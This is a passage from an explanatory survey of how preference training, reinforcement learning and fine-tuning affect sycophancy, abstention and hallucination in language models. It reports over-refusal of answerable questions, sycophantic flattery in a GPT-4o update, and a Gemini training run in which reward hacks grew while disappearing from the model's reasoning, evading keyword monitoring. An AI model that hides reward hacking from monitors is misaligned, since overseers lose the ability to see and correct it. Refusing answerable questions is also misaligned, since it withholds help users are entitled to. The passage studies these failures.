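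*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the preference is weaker and less uniform than this might imply. It examined three preference data sets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and took account of whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Even so, a small bias toward agreement in the other cases could matter, because training can turn a 55% preference into a much stronger tendency.

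OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later explained more fully that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Giving more weight to whether users liked a reply when they read it was enough to cause this, even if no rater meant to reward flattery.

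### Models that reject correct users

OpenAI's planned remedies in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* included changing its training methods and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. If such a change penalizes agreement whether or not the user is right, it addresses only one fault and could cause the opposite one, where the model rejects what a user says even when it is correct.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for this fault. The researchers collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly. They asked each question again, this time with the user suggesting the correct answer but saying they were not sure of it. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted the correct answer only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time.

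By comparison, Llama 2 accepted 75.2% of the corrections when prompted to reason step by step, but this method did poorly at preventing sycophancy. The researchers attribute both results to a tendency to rationalize whatever the user suggests, whether it is right or wrong. The figures for the fine-tuned models do not show how much the training lowered acceptance, because that depends on how often each model accepted corrections beforehand.

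The acceptance rate has the same weakness as accuracy. The user in this test was always right, so a model that agreed with everyone would score 100%. If the user were always wrong, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Both tests are needed to tell whether a model is judging the suggestion or responding the same way every time.

Training data can be one-sided in the same way. To avoid this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) built two training pairs from each trivia question. In one, the user proposes a wrong answer and the preferred reply disagrees and corrects it. In the other, the user proposes the right answer and the preferred reply agrees. This balance was meant to keep the model from learning to "always disagree". The paper does not report what unbalanced pairs would have done, but the reasoning is sound. If every example rewards disagreement,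 a model can earn the full reward without considering whether the user is right.

Instructions can be balanced in a similar way. One prompt in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) instructs the model to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. Another instructs it not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back", so it can still change its answer when the user offers a good reason.

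### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Preference training acts on a model's statements, which can differ from what the model has learned. They can also differ from what the model does, as Google found when a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The incident affected a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the incident, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

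According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

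Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

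## Reinforcement learning for reasoning can weaken abstention

Human raters reward confident errors that they don't notice. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this by having a program check the answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer, which earns 1 point if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Developers use RLVR to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

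Under this rule, a confident error earns nothing, and neither does "I don't know", because every problem in an ordinary training set has a solution. Arora, Liu and colleagues point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) that even an unlikely guess therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining, as it does under accuracy scoring.

One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and a model makes ten attempts, of which one is right, six are wrong and three are abstentions. The average score is 0.1, so the right answer is 0.9 above average and each of the other attempts is 0.1 below. Together, the seven answers are 0.3 above average and the three abstentions are 0.3 below, so training pushes the model towards answering even though six of its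 seven answers were wrong. If none of the ten attempts is right, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training doesn't encourage abstention even then.

### Making competition problems unanswerable

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much this kind of training reduces abstention. They started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, many from mathematics competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems so that they had no answer. For each problem, o3-mini could choose among five kinds of change, or decline to alter it:

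- **Delete a key fact.** A sponsored race loses its length, so nobody can work out the total donation.
- **Make a key fact vague.** A girl has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
- **Add an unrealistic condition.** A machine fills 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- **Ask about something else.** Three people share some marbles, and the question is how many a fourth person has.
- **Delete the question.** The problem gives the facts but asks for nothing definite.

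In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and then erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from a list that ran from 1 to 69. The altered version omits the starting number, so 7 is still possible, but so is 37, from a list running from 27 to 44. A model with ordinary training assumed without any basis that there were 18 numbers, did the arithmetic correctly, and answered 37.

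Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's alterations and judged 86.93% of them correct, but they agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It can be hard to tell whether an olympiad problem is unanswerable, and one published example is doubtful. In it, the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15, and the task is to find "the previous angle", which many readers would take to mean the angle just mentioned, 22.5 degrees. Training on a flawed alteration like this rewards the model for refusing a question it could answer.

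Shi and colleagues first trained four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on only the solvable problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, so the models could abstain but were never rewarded for it. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 human-checked problems from their own dataset of altered problems, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

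Refusal rates fell for every model on every dataset, and eleven of the twelve rates were below 0.1 after training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, the rate fell from 0.30 to 0.08. However, the models seldom refused even before training, so training reduced a tendency to refuse that was already weak and unreliable.

### Mixing unanswerable problems into training

The fix was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mix. The last column shows the average of the published accuracies on five sets of solvable math problems, including AMC23.

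| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, SUM | Accuracy, AMC23 | Accuracy, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
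| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.34 → 0.32 |

The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions, but lost an average of 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy on solvable ones. The largest losses were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so the drop from 0.55 to 0.47 is about three problems. Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but does not make the 40 problems more representative. All four models lost accuracy on this set, though, so the loss is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

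A larger share of unanswerable problems should make refusing more attractive. Suppose a share u of the training problems is unanswerable, the model cannot tell which ones, and it solves the others with probability q. Answering then earns (1 − u)q on average and refusing earns u, so refusing pays when

q < u / (1 − u).

This cutoff is about 0.01 for a 1% mix, 0.11 for 10% and 0.43 for 30%. At 50% it reaches 1, and a model that can't tell the problems apart would do best by refusing everything.

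Real models can partly tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, and none of the four collapsed in this way, but the results moved in the predicted direction. Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B's average refusal rate stayed below 0.2 at that share, then rose to about 0.8 at 10% and 0.95 at 30% and 50%. Its average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 with no unanswerable problems in the mix to 0.45 with half. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.36 to 0.25, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not learn to refuse until the share reached 30%, and it lost little accuracy until 50%.

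These losses may reflect over-refusal, but Shi and colleagues did not report how often the models refused solvable problems. The models also had fewer solvable problems to learn from, which alone could have lowered their accuracy. The factual results are even harder to interpret because the test used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware, with no matching set of answerable ones. A refusal rate of 0.99 could mean that the model had learned good judgement from mathematics, or that it now refused almost any factual question.

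The repair kept the same algorithm but changed the problems in the training set, which also changed which refusals could earn reward. Its success rules out a fixed inability to recognize unanswerable problems, at least in the three larger models. It does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the objective, because rewarding correct refusals has no effect until the training set contains questions the model should refuse.

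There was also still no penalty for guessing on a solvable problem. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but the reward favored only detecting a defective problem, not saying that a sound one was too hard.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did count refusals of solvable problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two stages, first on 4,600 example responses and then with reinforcement learning on a mix in which about 30% of the problems were unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also correctly explained what was missing, as judged by a second model. On a solvable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1. (Correct formatting earned a further point in every case.)

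The table gives results on their own test, including versions trained without one part of the method.

| Version | Solvable: right | Solvable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No penalty for refusing solvable problems | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

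When trained without unanswerable problems, the model almost entirely stopped refusing, much like the models that Shi and colleagues trained on solvable problems alone. Adding them to the training data reduced false answers to unanswerable questions from 96% to 32%. But on solvable problems, the full method gave 10.3 percentage points fewer right answers and 9.6 points fewer wrong ones than the version without unanswerable data, so the extra refusals replaced right answers about as often as wrong ones.

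With the penalty removed, neither a refusal nor a wrong answer to a solvable problem earns any reward, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Without the penalty, the model refused more than a third of the solvable problems. The two experiments used different models and data, but this result makes it more likely that over-refusal caused some of the accuracy loss in Shi and colleagues' models at the higher mixes.

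Asking for an explanation makes an abstention more useful, since the user can supply the missing fact. It also limits the reward the model can get by saying "I don't know" to everything. The example responses in the first stage contributed more to this skill than the reward for explaining did. The model refused and explained correctly on only 8.5% of the unanswerable problems without the examples, compared with 50.2% without the reward.

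The penalty also makes refusing a solvable problem worse than getting it wrong, which discourages the model from abstaining when a problem is beyond its ability. Rewards that give abstention a separate value on such problems can avoid this.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing context or no known answer. Another model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

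In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science. This result fits the account of RLVR above but does not test it directly, because both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

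Tülu 3 is an open model with a version released after each stage of training, so the effect of each stage on abstention can be measured separately. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then reduced it. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data contained too few such questions.

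Letting one model, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. The written reasoning often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answer.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found the same pattern in newer models. When Qwen3-4B explicitly noted in its reasoning that a fact was missing, it went on to give a made-up answer more than two times in five. If the model can detect the gap, a small push might be enough to make it abstain. Li and Gu tried two:

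1. They added a two-sentence prompt telling the model to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. Correct abstentions rose from 47.0% to 74.8%, and abstentions on solvable problems from 0.0% to 0.6%.
2. They trained the model, without the prompt, to imitate its own behaviour with the prompt. This took ten updates on a single problem about the cost of a phone call that left out the initial rate. Correct abstentions rose to 86.1% and false ones to 3.2%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell from 90.6% to 87.1%.

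Ten updates on the same phone problem with the missing rate restored had no such effect, leaving correct abstentions at 45.8%. Training on one problem is unlikely to have taught the model to recognize missing facts in history and graduate-level science, where abstention also improved. More likely, the model could already recognize many of them, and the training made it abstain when it did. Li and Gu did not test the model before its reasoning training, so their results do not establish that this training caused its failure to abstain.

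### Evidence from larger models

The best-known early sign of the problem in a leading commercial model was in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), which reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The older reasoning model o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%. Its successor o3 had a higher accuracy, 59%, but also a higher hallucination rate, 33%. The smaller o4-mini had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%.

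OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o3 answered 92 of every hundred and o1 answered 63. On net, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, which is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 of the credit for a right one. OpenAI said it did not know the cause. Both models had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning and differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

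Some current frontier models abstain often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight frontier models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0%. Some of these abstentions may have been justified, because a model may not know the answer even when it is listed.

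But replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. A high abstention rate was therefore a poor sign that a model could tell when no option was right. Without versions of the models from before and after reinforcement learning, we can't know how much that stage affected how often they abstained or how well they recognized that no option was right.

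### Search agents

A search agent is a model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and decides when to answer. It needs to abstain when it cannot find evidence for an answer. Giving a model access to a search engine can weaken abstention even without further training. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% and lowered abstention accuracy on unanswerable ones by 12.8%.

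Reinforcement learning can weaken abstention much further. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested agents on questions after removing the passages that contained the answers from the search collection. Qwen2.5-7B initially abstained on 47% of these questions. They then trained it on answerable questions, rewarding only answers that exactly matched the correct one. Within 100 training steps, abstention fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

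The original 47% is less impressive than it looks. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was removed than when it was present. Much of the abstention that training eliminated therefore had little to do with whether the evidence existed, although an agent may also abstain because it failed to find evidence that was there.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests the same repair as Shi and colleagues, mixing unanswerable questions into the training of a search agent, with and without earlier supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of successful searching. The table gives averages over three question sets, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

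| Unanswerable share | No earlier stage: right | Wrong | Refused | With earlier stage: right | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 45.7% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |

Without the earlier stage, the 10% mix reduced errors and lost no right answers. Raising the mix from 10% to 20% removed about three wrong answers for each right one lost, but raising it from 20% to 30% removed fewer wrong answers than right ones. With the earlier stage, the same mixes barely affected refusals.

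A likely reason is that the agent almost never refused after learning from the supervised examples. As Yang and colleagues note, reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so a reward for refusing has no effect if the model never refuses. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues included refusals in the supervised examples instead, the agent refused 11% to 13% of the questions, whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples.

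## Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" can make it refuse what it knows

If a model never abstains, supervised fine-tuning can give it examples of abstaining to learn from, but someone has to decide which questions should be answered with "I don't know." The right choice depends on the model, because a question that one model cannot answer may be easy for another.

### Taking labels from the model's own mistakes

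Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used the model's own errors to decide. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set with known answers.
2. Compare its replies with the correct answers.
3. Mark the questions it got right as certain and the rest as uncertain.
4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.

In the main version, every example reply gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answers to the uncertain questions with a phrase like "I don't know", and later studies usually test this variant.

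R-Tuning made models much more likely to refuse unanswerable questions, but its tests did not penalize over-refusal. On three sets of unanswerable questions, R-Tuning models with 3 to 13 billion parameters refused 87% to 99%, while ordinary fine-tuned versions refused 1% to 35%. These sets contain no questions that the models should have answered. On ordinary questions, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy only among those the model chose to answer, so refusing too many would not lower the score.

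### Fewer errors and fewer right answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted both faults when they used R-Tuning as a baseline for their method. They asked the model each training question 256 times and changed the label to "I don't know" only if every attempt was wrong. For plain fine-tuning, they used the correct answer as the label for every question. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with abstentions calculated by subtraction.

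| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompting only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |

After R-Tuning, Qwen lost more than half of its right answers, but it avoided about four wrong answers for each right one it lost. Its risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, fell from 73% to 54%, so it was better than chance at choosing which questions to decline.

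Llama's risk stayed at about 62%. If the prompted model had withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as the R-Tuned one, it would have been right on 20.1% of the questions and wrong on 33.3%, almost exactly the R-Tuning result. Refusals may not explain all of Llama's drop in accuracy, though. Plain fine-tuning, which produced no refusals, lowered its accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for R-Tuning.

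A question got the label "I don't know" only if the model failed it in all 256 attempts. Even a question that the model answers correctly only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in that many attempts, and would then keep its ordinary answer. Few of the "I don't know" labels can therefore have been on questions the model knew, so refusal must have spread from questions it could not answer to others that it could.

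The damage was much smaller when the models also received documents from a search. With these documents, R-Tuning lowered Qwen's share of wrong answers from 46.5% to 35.6%, and its accuracy fell only from 38.6% to 37.7%. Llama gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than before.

R-Tuning appears to do far more damage on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, but most of that damage may be lost ability rather than over-refusal. The prompted model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. Plain fine-tuning also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%, and all the other answers were wrong. If R-Tuning reduced the model's ability by a similar amount, the model could still solve about 16% of the problems, and its refusals withheld right answers to about 14%. The rest of the fall from 83.0%, about 67 percentage points, would be lost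 ability.

The first two versions probably lost the ability because fine-tuning on bare answers taught them to reply without working through the problem. A third version was also trained to say "I don't know" to questions that the model never got right, but its example replies included the model's own written reasoning. It abstained on 0.9% of the mathematics problems and solved 79.5%.

### Two faults in the labels

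In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), training on "I don't know" labels caused similar losses. Accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, which come from real searches. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite these results in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* and attribute such losses to two faults in the labels, which they call static and dynamic conflict.

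Static conflict occurs when questions with similar internal representations in the model have opposite labels. Suppose the training set contains ten questions about the capitals of small provinces, and the model gets four right. Those four questions keep their answers, and the answers to the other six are replaced with "I don't know". If the model's representations of the ten questions are nearly identical, the best it can learn is to refuse such questions 60% of the time. If it then always gives its most likely reply, it refuses all ten, which avoids six errors but withholds four right answers.

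The mix of examples can make this worse. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every ordinary answer. Suppose the model got seven of the ten questions right, and the training set repeats each refusal four times. The set then has twelve refusals and seven answers for these questions, so the most likely reply is still "I don't know". In general, if each refusal counts k times as much as each answer, a model that imitates its training data perfectly will refuse whenever its chance of being right is below k/(1 + k). The weight k acts like the error penalty λ, even though supervised fine-tuning has no explicit penalty. Real models don't follow the mix this closely. The search agents described earlier refused about as often whether refusals made up 10% or 30% of their examples.

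Zhu and colleagues looked for static conflict by comparing the model's internal representations of the questions. Many "I don't know" questions had a representation very similar to that of a question that kept its answer. They argue that correctness is a poor basis for dividing questions because a tiny change in the representation can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model's certainty changes more smoothly, so similar questions tend to have similar levels of certainty.

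Dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while its labels stay fixed. Suppose it initially gives the right option a probability of 0.3, so the label becomes "I don't know". Training on other questions then raises the probability to 0.6. The model could now answer correctly, but the label still trains it to refuse.

Zhu and colleagues measured how common this is by briefly fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. Before this training, the model had given the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 multiple-choice questions. Afterward, that probability was higher on 3,571 of them, or 69%. This overstates the problem, because a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as much as one from 0.3 to 0.6. On TriviaQA, where they measured correctness as the share of right answers in ten attempts, only 12% to 23% of such questions improved, depending on the amount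 of training.

### Filtering out the conflicts

Their remedy, called CRaFT, chooses the training examples more carefully:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question.
2. Fine-tune a copy on questions that the model already answers correctly and confidently, and measure correctness again.
3. Discard the questions that the model initially got wrong but on which the copy did no worse.
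4. Of the remaining wrong ones, label those with the lowest certainty "I don't know". Of the right ones, keep those with the highest certainty, with their original answers.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the result.

Step 3 addresses dynamic conflict, and step 4 addresses static conflict. But step 4 also leaves out many of the questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, so the training data has few examples of refusing them.

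The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Labelling by correctness alone is Zhu and colleagues' version of R-Tuning.

| Method | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Original model, told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't | 50.0% | 17.0% | 53.9% | 20.8% |
| Labels by correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
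| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

CRaFT is meant to fix over-refusal, but it usually made the model refuse more than labelling by correctness did. In eight comparisons (two models, each on four question sets), it produced fewer wrong answers in seven and fewer right answers in seven. On MMLU, it reduced Llama 3's wrong answers by 12.0 percentage points and its right answers by 10.6.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report an improvement in all eight comparisons on their Truthful Helpfulness Score. The score is the share of right answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones, where λ is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore ranges from about 0.4 to 4.1, and is highest where the original model was most accurate. With λ fixed at 1, CRaFT is still ahead in six of the eight comparisons, but its largest gain for Llama 3 is 1.4 points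 per hundred questions.

Testing the two filters separately gives mixed evidence for the diagnosis. On MMLU, each filter alone raised Llama 3's score, and using both raised it most. On TriviaQA, the certainty filter, which is meant to reduce static conflict, lowered the score from 18.8 to 12.8 when used alone, while the filter for dynamic conflict raised it to 20.5.

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to CRaFT, directly targets the spread of refusals. It estimates how each "I don't know" example changes the model's parameters. A useful example makes the model more likely to refuse questions it cannot answer, but the same change may also make it refuse questions it can answer. GRAIT gives more weight to examples where the first effect exceeds the second by a wider margin. The paper reports better overall results than earlier refusal-training methods. The approach could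 also help when every label is right, as nearly all were in Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning.

### Training on answers the model does not know

Fine-tuning a model only on examples that contain answers can cause the opposite fault, making it answer when it doesn't know. Li, Tang and Yang, in *Know the Unknown*, suspect that ordinary instruction data emphasizes answers over the limits of the model's knowledge. Wei and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning eliminated Qwen's abstentions and raised its share of wrong answers from 61.4% to 78.7%, while its share of right answers fell slightly.

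*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when a model is trained on questions it can't answer from what it knows, it can lower its training error by learning what kind of reply usually follows such questions. If those replies are specific names and dates, it learns to produce plausible names and dates.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of TriviaQA. The first gave the correct answer to every question, and the model trained on it answered wrongly more often as the test questions became less familiar. The second labeled unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly abstained on such questions instead. The third had just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Refusal labels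 that don't match what the model knows therefore only teach it to refuse more often.

A multiple-choice test supports the same explanation. When the correct option was always B or C in the unfamiliar training examples, the model tended to choose B or C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was.

Kang and colleagues could also produce either fault by changing only the penalty for abstaining. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

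Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also damage what it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

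The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and lost some of what it knew before. When it trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the best-known test questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Training only on the best-known facts kept that accuracy above 98% throughout.

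Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to accuracy during training:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown example hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it.

They then relabelled the unknown facts, half of the training set, as "I don't know". After 50 passes with the original labels, the model answered every question and got 38.8% right. With the new labels, it answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per hundred questions, it gave about 40 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones. This is a much better trade-off than R-Tuning achieved in Wei and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the test questions here covered the same kinds of fact as the training set. Relabelling also prevented most of the damage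 from longer training.

### Harm that the labels do not explain

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that training on unknown facts probably teaches a model to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later disputed this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the loss of accuracy on known facts in smaller open models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on such facts outside the training set reached 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts.

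Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model was just learning to guess, in which case the subject of the new facts should not matter. They taught it the countries of imaginary places, some with names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. With a million new facts, the model learned both sets completely, but the realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4.

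Partly scrambled names had intermediate effects. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more like real ones in the model's internal representations. The new facts apparently overwrote similar old ones. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece made the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

This kind of harm can be reduced without teaching the model to refuse. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and new facts together, penalizing it for moving too far from the copy's predictions. The drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. These tests measured only accuracy, so they do not rule out that training on unknown facts also weakens abstention, as Kang and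 colleagues' results suggest.

The order of training also affects how many questions a model answers correctly. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced correct answers, while teaching them second preserved correct answers and still taught both kinds of refusal. This problem depends on how the two stages interact, so choosing better labels for each stage would not reveal it.

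Over-refusal can also start in pretraining, before anyone writes a label. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models learn during pretraining to represent prompts that only look toxic much like prompts that are toxic, so training a model to refuse the toxic ones makes it refuse the harmless ones too. The paper's proposed remedy, training the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

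## Giving abstention its own reward: TruthRL

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to decide in advance which questions the model should refuse, and those labels can become outdated as the model changes during training. Reinforcement learning can do without them because it scores each response the model gives. Under the usual right-or-wrong reward, an abstention scores the same as an error. TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues tested against R-Tuning, separates the two by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is an error penalty (λ) of 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 0.5.

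### How GRPO scores a group of answers

TruthRL trains with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative to PPO that needs less computation. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a KL penalty as in RLHF.

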